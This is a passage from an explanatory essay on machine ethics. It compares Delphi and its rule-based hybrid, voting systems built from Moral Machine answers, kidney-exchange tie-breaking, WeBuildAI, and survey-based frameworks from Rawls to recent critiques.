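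The researchers call this an approximation to a top-down method because they decided which gaps to fill. But crowdworkers still supplied the answers, so the method can correct only mistakes that most annotators recognise, such as denying a right to homeless people.

### The hybrid version: adding moral rules

Jiang and colleagues' other repair combined Delphi's predictions with rules based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people use implicitly. The hybrid includes ten of Gert's principles, among them rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving.

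Delphi called "performing genocide" wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. The hybrid would handle the longer sentence as follows:

1. A program splits it at "if" into "performing genocide" and "it creates jobs", while GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the whole.
2. Delphi judges the sentence, its parts and the paraphrases.
3. COMET, a language model trained on common-sense knowledge, infers likely causes and effects of the act. Software searches these inferences for morally important terms and applies Gert's rules.
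4. All the judgements become points in a graph, and a line joins any two that contradict each other.
5. A maximum-satisfiability solver, a program that looks for the choice satisfying as many weighted conditions as possible, decides which judgements to keep. The majority of those becomes the final verdict.

The solver maximises this score:

score = total weight of the judgements kept + number of contradictions removed

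It removes a contradiction by dropping at least one of the two judgements. Delphi's judgements of the sentence and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1.

The published example is a graph for a similar phrase, "mass genocide for greater good". The table shows an invented graph for the sentence about jobs. Only Delphi's verdicts on the full sentence and on "performing genocide" are real.

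| Judgement | Verdict | Weight | Contradicts the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | okay | 3 | – |
| "Committing genocide to create jobs" | wrong | 3 | yes |
| "Carrying out genocide to provide employment" | wrong | 3 | yes |
| "Performing genocide" | wrong | 1 | yes |
| "It creates jobs" | good | 1 | no |
| Rule against killing | wrong | 1 | yes |

Keeping all six judgements scores 12, the sum of their weights, and removes no contradictions. Dropping Delphi's original "okay" loses 3 points but removes all four contradictions, for a score of 9 + 4 = 13. Keeping it and dropping the four judgements against it scores only 4 + 4 = 8, so the solver discards the "okay". Of the five remaining judgements, four are "wrong" and one is "good", so the final verdict is "wrong". A user can trace this result and see that the solver kept the approval of creating jobs, but the four "wrong"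 judgements outnumbered it.

A simple vote among all six judgements would have given the same answer. So would a vote in the published graph, where Delphi labelled the original phrase neutral and nearly all the other judgements were negative. Much of the hybrid's benefit may therefore come from asking Delphi the same question in several ways, which reduces the effect of any one misleading phrase. The published results compare the hybrid only with Delphi alone, so they don't show how much the solver or Gert's rules contributed.

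In that comparison, the hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate on morally charged queries from the public page and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. It is therefore more accurate overall only if more than about 35% of queries resemble the morally charged ones, since 3.7 × 0.35 is about equal to 2.0 × 0.65. A designer might accept lower overall accuracy anyway, because approving of genocide is far worse than misjudging etiquette. The 3.7-point gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers had picked queries that Delphi found hard, and almost any change to a system will correct some of its known failures.

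The rules also restore some of the influence that the researchers had tried to give up by having the model learn from examples. They chose Gert's list, the terms that trigger each rule, and the exceptions, such as treating a killing as neutral when the act seems mainly to protect life. They write that using Gert's theory doesn't mean they endorse it, and that other rules could be used instead.

The researchers also chose the solver weights that worked best on development data, and took the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer to each difficult query. The 3.7-point gain is therefore a gain in agreement with annotators. If one of Gert's rules overrode a prejudice that most of them shared, the test would count the resulting answer as an error.

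## Turning predicted judgements into decisions

A designer who wants a machine to act on predicted judgements has to decide whose answers count, how to combine them when they conflict, and whether the machine should choose at all.

Answers collected to describe people's moral judgements can also be used to automate decisions. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad has described the original purpose of the Moral Machine experiment as purely descriptive. Yet Awad and two of the experiment's other authors also co-wrote a proposal to automate ethical decisions using the answers it collected.

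### A vote among 1.3 million models

In that proposal, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from the problem that ethicists have not agreed on principles for a machine to follow. They would let models of people's preferences vote instead, but only on dilemmas that remain when there is no technical way to avoid the harm and the law doesn't settle the choice. Their method has four steps:

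1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. A choice model learns 23 weights for each visitor, covering the characters and their circumstances.
3. The system averages each weight over all the visitors to make one summary model.
4. In a new dilemma, the system adds up the weighted features of each outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest total.

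The third step saves time, since a car can't run 1.3 million models in the moment before a crash. It also makes the choice of voting rule mostly unimportant. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, given the preferences the summary model implies, the outcome with the highest total is a winner under most standard voting rules.

However, averaging the weights is itself a way of settling disagreements between voters. If two voters' models each give outcome A a lead of one point and a third voter's model gives outcome B a lead of three, the average lead is a third of a point for B, so the system chooses B although two of the three voters prefer A. The third voter's larger lead may not reflect a stronger preference, because the model's estimate of strength depends partly on how predictable a person's answers are, and someone can answer predictably without caring very much. This weakens the argument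 that B should win because one strong preference outweighs two mild ones.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked the summary model against a slower method that samples rankings from individual voters' models and counts them as votes. The two methods chose the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures measure how little averaging the voters' models changes the result, not how well those models represent the voters. Each voter made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights in their model. In simulations with ten weights per voter, the collective choice was right 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters, which is reasonable for random errors but not for errors that most voters share.

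Ariel Procaccia, one of the system's creators, told The Outline that the system would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who isn't one, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home. The last choice follows from the visitors' clicks, although many visitors used the website's sliders to indicate that cars should ignore social status. Procaccia called the system a proof of concept that was not ready for use.

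### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave survey answers a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm searches for the best set of swaps, using priorities that a committee usually sets.

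The researchers first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age had the most support, with 80 people for and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Whether a patient had dependents came fourth (18 to 5), and the researchers left it out because it had much less support.

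They then combined two versions of each of the top three factors into eight patient profiles. Another 289 workers judged all 28 possible pairs, choosing who should receive a single kidney. A logistic choice model turned the answers into scores:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
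| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The predicted chance that a respondent prefers one profile to another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. For the first two profiles this is 1 ÷ 1.236, or 81%. This doesn't mean respondents thought the first patient's life was four times as valuable as the second's.

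Partly for this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the plans that achieve that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Three low-scoring patients therefore always take precedence over two high-scoring ones.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard algorithm and the new one both matched about 61.7% of patients. The standard algorithm treated all profiles about equally, but the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. For these patients, a rule that only breaks ties can greatly affect whether they get a kidney.

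Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order barely changed who received a kidney, though in principle it could. Suppose one plan saves a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, and another saves two patients with the second profile. The first plan has the higher total with the original scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second has the higher total with the evenly spaced ones (1, 0.999 and so on down to 0.993), 1.998 to 1.993. The survey can't show which plan is right because its questions were only about single patients. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say an exchange should first consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

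### Stakeholders who build their own models

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) consulted the people who ran and used 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and assigns it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers would have to drive further.

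Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 23 participants from four groups: the charity's staff, food donors, recipient organisations and volunteer drivers. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other factors. A choice model learned weights for these factors from 40 to 50 of each participant's answers. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule. They then looked at cases where the rule and the learned model disagreed, and chose which would represent them. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

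This procedure let people notice and correct their own inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided when writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. A model fitted to the first set of answers would have treated this indecision as a preference or as noise.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With five options, it gives four points for first place, three for second and so on down to zero. The participants thought the weight of a person's vote should depend on their role, and on average they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. If the staff agree on a choice between two recipients, they need only the donors' support to win.

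A known weakness of ranking by points is that removing some options can reverse the order of two others. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. Counting one voter from each half, X gets six points and Y gets five, so X wins. If U and V are unavailable, X gets two points and Y gets three, so Y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. A single averaged model can't produce this reversal, but WeBuildAI keeps the individual rankings, so a food pantry that closes for the day could affect which of two others comes first.

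The software shows a staff member the top 12 recipients, with their points and how each group ranked them, and the staff member makes the decision. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than staff had, without increasing travel. Lee and colleagues also report that participants considered it fair. But the people who eat the food took no part, so they had less influence over the algorithm than the people who run the service. The researchers explain that these clients knew little about how the service worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. All but one of the participants were white.

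### Majorities that contradict themselves

The votes so far have been about which option to choose, but a system that also answers questions about reasons can run into a different problem. Suppose three judges must decide whether Ana owes her neighbour compensation for dead plants. All three agree that she owes it if she promised to water the plants and could have kept the promise, and not otherwise.

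| | Did she promise? | Could she have kept the promise? | Does she owe compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

When several judges vote on two premises and a conclusion that follows from them, the majority can accept both premises and reject the conclusion, even if each judge is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A network trained on majority labels could match all three labels and so give inconsistent judgements, and neither more data nor a better network would help.

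Two-thirds of the judges accept each premise, one-third accept both, and the same third accept the conclusion. These label distributions are consistent, and a contradiction appears only when someone turns each share into a verdict separately.

A designer can avoid this inconsistency by having the judges vote on the premises and deriving the conclusion, which means Ana must pay, or by having them vote only on the conclusion, which means she owes nothing. The first method imposes a result that two of the three judges reject. The second gives the majority the result it wants, but a majority also accepts each premise that counts against that result, so the panel can't give a reason for its decision that most judges would endorse. Consistent reasons matter more if the decision has to guide later cases, which favours the first method. The second seems easier to defend for a single decision with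 no wider consequences.

### What a minority gets

A group that is always outvoted has a more serious complaint. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what happens to such a group when a system averages people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues' system does. The analysis assumes a population of two groups, with all members of a group having the same preferences.

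Suppose 70% of voters care only about saving more lives and 30% care only about sparing people who cross legally. Their weights for lives and legality are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average is (0.7, 0.3). When the groups disagree about a dilemma, the minority wins only if the options differ more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.3, times as much in legality as in lives. Feffer and colleagues treat the weights as arrows and show that, if dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions,

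minority's share of disputed cases = angle between average and majority ÷ angle between minority and majority

Here the angles are 23° and 90°, so the minority, with 30% of the voters, wins 26% of the disputes. Its share falls as the angle between the groups grows, and at 150° it would win only about 13%.

This is less than a proportional share, but if everyone votes honestly, it is more than the minority would get from a separate majority vote on each dilemma, because the minority would lose every vote. The tyranny in the paper's title comes from dishonest voting. In the example, the majority could pretend to prefer jaywalkers by reporting weights of (0.90, −0.43). The average would then be (0.63, 0), and legality would no longer affect decisions. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence this way if it knows what the minority will report. They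 also prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group could gain by changing its report. When the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, at least one of them can always gain by changing its report.

Moral Machine visitors had little reason to vote strategically, because the website was presented as a study of opinion. Strategic voting is a greater risk in a project like WeBuildAI, where people know that their models will vote and can set the scores themselves. Feffer and colleagues note that the Borda rule doesn't remove this risk.

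One remedy is to take the median of each weight instead of the average, which removes any single voter's reason to lie. But in the example the medians are 1 for lives and 0 for legality, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Another method, random dictatorship, picks one voter at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority can expect to win 30% of disputes. It would also avoid the contradiction about Ana's plants, since each judge is consistent. But it leaves grave decisions to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. It is also hard to decide how often to draw a voter. If a carmaker drew one voter for its whole fleet, the minority would get everything or nothing. Drawing a new voter for each crash would mean treating identical crashes differently.

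Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion between the groups, because no voting rule can reconcile conflicting values by itself. Discussion may change minds, but it isn't guaranteed to protect a small group. To guarantee that protection, the designer has to exclude some matters from the vote, as the German rules for self-driving cars do by forbidding decisions based on age or gender. Noothigattu and colleagues' system can include such limits because it applies legal constraints before it counts preferences.

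### When the machine should not choose

All of these methods produce a decision even when opinion is almost evenly divided. People asked to allocate a kidney often prefer not to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a Penn State-led study presented in June 2026, tested whether language models also avoid choosing. It presented pairs of patients that people had judged in earlier studies to models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1.

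When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people in favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less reliably about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. The models differed more from people when several factors conflicted. On Freedman and colleagues' eight profiles, people usually put age before drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the other factors. People made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

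The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. Across 14 pairs, people gave the less popular answer 17.3% of the time, while each model, asked repeatedly, did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

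The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 with 14 billion weights, rose from 58.0% to 76.7% when it had to choose a patient, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when it could also flip a coin. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests, scored 77.6% and 64.4% after training on the same data. For patients described by three factors, the language model's general knowledge therefore gave it no clear advantage over the decision tree, which anyone can read.

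More than 60% of the fine-tuned models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* treats this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate, but it may be partly due to a limit of the data. People's coin flips were spread fairly evenly across the pairs of patients, which suggests that they depended more on the person than on the case, and the models had no information about who was answering. If people flipped a coin in a quarter of all cases regardless of the patients, a model that flipped at random equally often would also miss 75% of their flips.

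A system can use the predicted division of opinion to determine when to abstain, without imitating individual indecision. The study recommends showing users several plausible choices with their estimated frequencies, and keeping a record of abstentions for people to review. Someone must still receive the kidney, so abstaining means passing the decision to a doctor or committee, or holding a lottery.

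A kidney exchange could follow the survey when at least 75% of respondents are likely to agree and use a lottery otherwise. Freedman and colleagues' scores predict that 99.7% of respondents would prefer the top profile to the bottom one, so the exchange would follow the scores for that pair. But they predict that only 60% would prefer a 30-year-old heavy drinker to a 70-year-old light drinker if both had had skin cancer, so a lottery would decide between those two. With a threshold of 55%, the exchange would give the kidney to the younger patient, and the survey doesn't show which threshold to use.

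## Survey-based ethical frameworks compared with learned models

A kidney exchange that uses survey answers to break ties needs some reason to think those answers are worth following. A model that predicts the answers accurately doesn't provide one, because it predicts careless and prejudiced answers as readily as thoughtful ones. Survey-based frameworks try to provide that reason. They are procedures for deriving moral guidance from people's answers, with rules about whom to ask and how to correct and combine the answers. Delphi's developers present their model as a way of carrying out one such framework, which dates from 1951.

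### Rawls's decision procedure

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) looked for a reasonable method of deciding between people's competing interests. He proposed collecting moral judgements that are likely to be sound, looking for principles that would produce them, and then testing those principles.

The judgements have to come from competent judges, who are people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides and try to allow for their own prejudices. They must also be able to imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. Rawls did not define competence by the verdicts people give or the principles they accept. The principles are supposed to gain support from their fit with competent judges' verdicts, and that support would be circular if people counted as competent because they accepted the principles.

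Competent people can still judge badly, so Rawls counted only "considered" judgements, which meet seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding either way.
2. The judge has nothing personal to gain.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. Hypothetical cases don't count.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
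5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way.
7. The judge did not reach the verdict by systematically applying ethical principles.

The sixth condition removes disputed cases. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, none of their judgements count.

The next step is to find what Rawls called an explication. This is a set of principles, in ordinary language, that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts as the judges, case by case. For example, "Don't read what others keep private unless someone is in danger" might explicate the usual verdicts on a friend's diary, a flatmate's letters and the papers of a missing teenager. The judges need not have had this principle in mind.

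Rawls sets four tests for an ethical principle. It must fit the judgements of competent judges, they must come to accept it after open discussion, and it must settle disputed cases in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable. Finally, they should be willing to give up some of the judgements it was meant to explain when those judgements conflict with it. For example, Rawls observed that people often blame others for characteristics they could not have avoided, but frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule against it when someone points out the conflict.

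In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls developed this mutual correction into the method of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise principles and judgements in light of each other until the two agree. He had already allowed principles to correct judgements in the 1951 article, but he gave them a larger role in the book. Jiang and colleagues, however, describe the 1951 procedure as bottom-up and say that Rawls added top-down principles later.

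The philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer objected that Rawls's method makes morality subjective. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replies that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. O'Neil also stresses that the method relies on consensus among competent judges rather than on anyone's private intuitions. This defence depends on the restrictions Rawls placed on judges and judgements, so it doesn't apply to a survey without them.

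### Extracting principles from public answers

In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) also look for stated principles, but they start from the public's answers to short invented cases. They were responding to ethical codes that list values but give no guidance for when those values conflict. The German rules for self-driving cars, for example, prohibit offsetting victims against one another, yet under the same rules programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

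In one survey-based method, researchers write cases in which two values conflict and collect people's choices. They then use inductive logic programming to search for a rule that covers every case in which an action was preferable and no case in which it was not. The rule can guide a machine, and a version in ordinary language can serve as policy.

They illustrate this with a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medicine. The robot can accept the refusal or notify a doctor. Each action receives a whole-number score for how far it satisfies or violates three duties: to minimise harm, to maximise benefit and to respect the patient's autonomy. The rule compares the scores for notifying with those for accepting:

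notify if harm difference ≥ 1, or if benefit difference ≥ 2 and autonomy difference ≥ −1

A positive harm difference means that notifying prevents harm better. The robot therefore notifies the doctor if the refusal would cause any harm. It also notifies the doctor if the patient would lose a substantial benefit, as long as notifying doesn't reduce autonomy by more than one point. If the medicine relieves only mild symptoms and the benefit difference is 1, the rule gives no reason to notify.

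A patient or doctor can read this rule and argue with it, which nobody can do with Delphi's weights. But the result depends on the scores, and scoring the loss of a painkiller as 2 instead of 1 largely decides the case before the rule is applied. The method also can't fit two respondents who disagree about the same case, because the rule would have to both favour notifying and not favour it. Somebody has to settle such disagreements first, perhaps by majority vote. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the public can be biased or poorly informed and that a majority can persistently disadvantage a minority.

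### Predicting what better-informed people would say

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, try to correct for ignorance and bias. They begin with a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. A model trained on such decisions would learn the effects of tiredness and favouritism along with the surgeon's moral views.

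One proposal is to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned similarly in the 1970s when he argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The proposal is based on ideal observer theory, which holds, roughly, that we are justified in believing an act wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind.

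Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg survey people about which features matter and use the answers to decide which acts are of the same kind. A machine learning model then works with those features instead of every word in a description. They prefer this to learning from raw text because a model trained on raw text may predict which acts people call wrong without showing why.

Supporters of correcting survey answers for ignorance, confusion or bias maintain that this does not impose outside standards. Most people agree that moral judgements shouldn't rest on these faults, and criticise others for them. The corrected judgement is therefore supposed to be closer to what a person really values than the original answer.

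### A separate model for each person

*How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data* (Over and Greenberg, 2025) has the more modest aim of showing people which considerations best predict their own moral judgements. Working for Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online self-assessment tools, Over and Greenberg asked 359 participants in the United States to each rate about 130 of 323 scenarios from 0 (not immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral).

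Over and Greenberg started with 38 possible principles. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rated how immoral each scenario was according to each principle, and a person chose the score when the two models clearly disagreed. Over and Greenberg then fitted a linear regression for each participant. It predicts the participant's ratings by multiplying each score by a personal weight and adding the results. For example, suppose a lie scores 4 for dishonesty and 1 for unfairness. If a participant's weights for these principles are 0.8 and 0.3, the predicted rating is 3.2 + 0.3, or 3.5.

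They reduced the 38 principles to 15 dimensions, including dishonesty, emotional pain, loyalty, authority, property rights and utilitarianism. Christianity is the only religion among them, because the US sample was unlikely to contain enough followers of any other.

The median R², the share of variation in a person's ratings that the model accounts for, was 0.47. The mean was 0.38, which suggests that the model fitted some participants very badly. More than half of the participants needed eight dimensions or fewer, and nobody needed more than 13. Dishonesty was the most widely used dimension, but 14% of participants had a weight of zero for it. Some of them may still care about honesty, since the dimensions overlap and a related one could account for their ratings.

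The weights also depend on the scores from GPT-4o and Claude, so a participant who cares deeply about honesty but disagrees with those two models about which acts are dishonest will get a low weight for honesty. The individual models still preserve disagreement that an average would hide. When participants rated someone who cooks and eats their own dog after a car kills it, the average score was 3.3, but 26% gave the highest possible score and 8% gave the lowest.

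### How the approaches compare

| | Who answers | Which answers drop out | States principles? | Treatment of disagreement | Authority claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls (1951) | Competent judges | Hypothetical, hasty, uncertain or unstable judgements | Yes | Principles should settle disputed cases later | Justified principles |
| Awad and colleagues (2020) | The public or experts | Cases without a consensus | Yes | Someone settles it before the program learns a rule | Guidance for policy and machines |
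| Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg | The public | None, but the method corrects for ignorance, confusion and bias | Relevant features | Predicts each side's corrected judgement | Judgements that meet people's own standards |
| Over and Greenberg | 359 people in the US | None on moral grounds | 15 weighted dimensions | One model per person | None about moral truth |
| Delphi | Mainly US crowdworkers | Some controversial cases, through its source datasets | No | Usually one label per situation | Description only |
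| ETHICS | Crowdworkers and forum voters | Disputed cases | No | Filters it out | A test of widely shared judgements |
| Scruples | Forum voters and crowdworkers | Answers from workers who often disagree with others | No | Keeps vote shares | A record of a community's judgements |

Rawls's procedure and ETHICS both set aside disputed cases, but for different reasons. ETHICS tests whether a model gives the uncontroversial answers and doesn't try to resolve the disputed cases. Rawls wanted to use the uncontroversial answers to find principles that could settle the disputes. Without principles, there is no comparable way to justify extending a judgement from a clear case to a contested one. Delphi also labels new cases, but only by their similarity to its training examples.

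### Does Delphi implement Rawls's procedure?

Jiang and colleagues write that Rawls's procedure foreshadowed Delphi, and that they "scale up the implementation of Rawls's proposal". They describe the procedure as showing moral scenarios to various people and analysing the answers for common patterns. This description omits most of the conditions Rawls placed on judges and judgements.

Many of the crowdworkers may well have been competent by Rawls's standard, since he didn't require exceptional intelligence or special training. But their entry tests checked whether they could do the task, not whether they were open-minded or able to imagine the interests of people unlike themselves. Being able to imagine those interests matters here because most of the workers whose demographics are known were white Americans, while the situations they judged concern many other people.

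The judgements fall further short of Rawls's requirements. Crowdworkers had little to fear or gain from any particular verdict, as he required, but they mostly judged brief descriptions without investigating the facts or hearing from anyone involved. The Norm Bank doesn't record how certain they were. It also has only one answer for most situations, so it can't show whether other competent people would agree.

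It is less clear whether the labels meet Rawls's condition that judges not apply principles. Most of the Norm Bank comes from rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote themselves. Rawls allowed judges to use common-sense rules, such as keeping promises, so labels from this source may be acceptable. The Moral Stories labels are not, because their writers were given rules to work from, and a search for principles behind the labels would partly recover those rules.

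One could reasonably relax the ban on hypothetical cases, since they let researchers change one fact at a time and philosophers use them constantly. The requirement to investigate the facts and hear all sides is harder to give up, because without it there is much less reason to trust the verdict.

Even with better labels, Delphi would not produce an explication. Rawls required principles that an ordinary competent person could understand and apply, but Delphi outputs more verdicts. Rawls noted that a considered judgement doesn't include the reasons for it, so predicted judgements only add to what the principles have to explain. Delphi's hybrid version contains stated principles, but its developers took them from Bernard Gert's theory instead of deriving them from the labels.

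A model's accuracy on held-out survey answers corresponds roughly to Rawls's test of fit. His other tests require discussion among competent people, who may decide that a principle is right and their earlier verdict was wrong. A model that gave the revised verdict would be marked wrong if it were scored against the earlier one.

Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium" but call it a firm bottom-up foundation for doing so. The foundation is weaker than they suggest, because it consists mostly of judgements Rawls would have excluded. A rule like the robot caregiver's is closer to an explication, since people can read it, discuss it and reject it. But if the rule came from quick answers to hypothetical cases, it would still lack the support Rawls wanted.

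### The critique by Talat and colleagues

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better data would not rescue projects like Delphi. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. The labels record the opinions of particular people at a particular time.
2. The average of those opinions is not a standard of right and wrong.
3. A system that issues moral verdicts prescribes conduct, whatever its authors say.
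4. Such a system therefore presents average opinion as a standard of conduct, and greater accuracy would not make this acceptable.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* replies to the 2021 preprint of this critique.

Both sides accept that the data record opinions, but Talat and colleagues add that some labels don't record moral opinions. Delphi returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you are Mormon and if you are pregnant, although the first concerns a religious rule and the second concerns health. They also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing. Answers to short texts may therefore be a poor guide even to the same people's judgements in other settings.

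**Averages are not ethics.** According to the reply, which is neutral on whether there are moral truths, a philosopher who believes in them could treat moral judgements like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, whose errors average out. But this works only if people's errors are mostly independent. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging an act correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, that falls to about 2%. Survey results can't show which situation applies, because they don't include the correct answer.

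Talat and colleagues point out that slavery once had institutional support and that later generations may find some of our own views just as unacceptable. This is a good reason not to equate majority opinion with what is right, but it fits less well with their claim that morality, unlike the weight of an ox, has no single verifiable answer. If earlier majorities were wrong about slavery, there was something for them to be wrong about, even if nobody could measure it. It is therefore safer to conclude that an average of moral opinions needs further justification than to claim that averaging them is always a category error.

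They also argue that moral views develop through debate, and that deriving norms from existing judgements is "populism without democracy". Such a system relies on majority opinion, but nobody can vote on the result or challenge it. This objection is convincing when people use predictions to settle a question, but it doesn't apply when they use them as evidence in a debate, as they might use an opinion poll.

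A related objection is that the labels contradict each other, so a moral framework built from them would contradict itself. The reply rejects this because reflective equilibrium also starts with conflicting judgements and tries to reconcile them. That is true of reflective equilibrium, but Delphi doesn't reconcile its labels. When similar examples have conflicting labels, training favours the more common one, whatever the reasons behind it. The reply admits that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way reflective equilibrium requires.

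One objection to Delphi is that its verdicts are prescriptions. In reply, Delphi has been compared to the World Values Survey, which has collected people's moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country. The social scientists who run the survey don't endorse those answers, so reporting moral opinions need not mean prescribing them.

The comparison shows that Talat and colleagues' premise is too broad. Whether a sentence prescribes something depends partly on how people use it, and researchers can study a model's verdicts without recommending them. But the World Values Survey names the population and reports answers that people gave, whereas Delphi predicts an answer to a question that perhaps nobody in the data considered, and its wording doesn't mention the respondents. The reply acknowledges that people tend to attribute intentions to a model's text, so users may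 well take a prediction as advice.

The developers also relied on moral standards of their own. The reply says they used "prescriptive top-down constraints" to evaluate Delphi, including majority votes and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its example is the declaration's ban on slavery, which excludes the views of anyone who supports slavery. Using such constraints is easy to defend morally, but it means the project was not entirely descriptive.

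Accuracy doesn't make a verdict legitimate. Talat and colleagues describe moral prediction models as "unsafe at any accuracy". Part of their concern is accountability. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgements, but they don't know about or control the new verdicts that a model derives from those judgements. A person harmed by such a verdict may not know whom to challenge or on what grounds.

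The reply says that people should decide whether and how to apply moral predictions. This lets others hold an organisation responsible for using them, but the person affected still needs to know the reasons for the decision. The robot caregiver's patient could object that a treatment's benefit is not substantial enough to justify calling the doctor. If Delphi told the patient only "it's wrong", the patient would have no comparable reason to dispute.

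Talat and colleagues suggest building machines with safety features instead, much as cars have seat belts, which protect people without making moral judgements. This works well for harms that designers can foresee, but less well for a program that must respond to almost any request. Someone must also make moral judgements to choose the safety rules.

Their conclusion therefore applies to systems that present predicted opinions as advice or act on them without further justification. It does not show that every model of moral opinion prescribes conduct, or that such models have no legitimate use in research.

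### Can better answers close the gap?

Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a purely descriptive system must "get lucky with ethical inputs" to produce ethical outputs. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal can be read as an attempt to rely less on luck by removing known causes of error before anyone acts on the answers.

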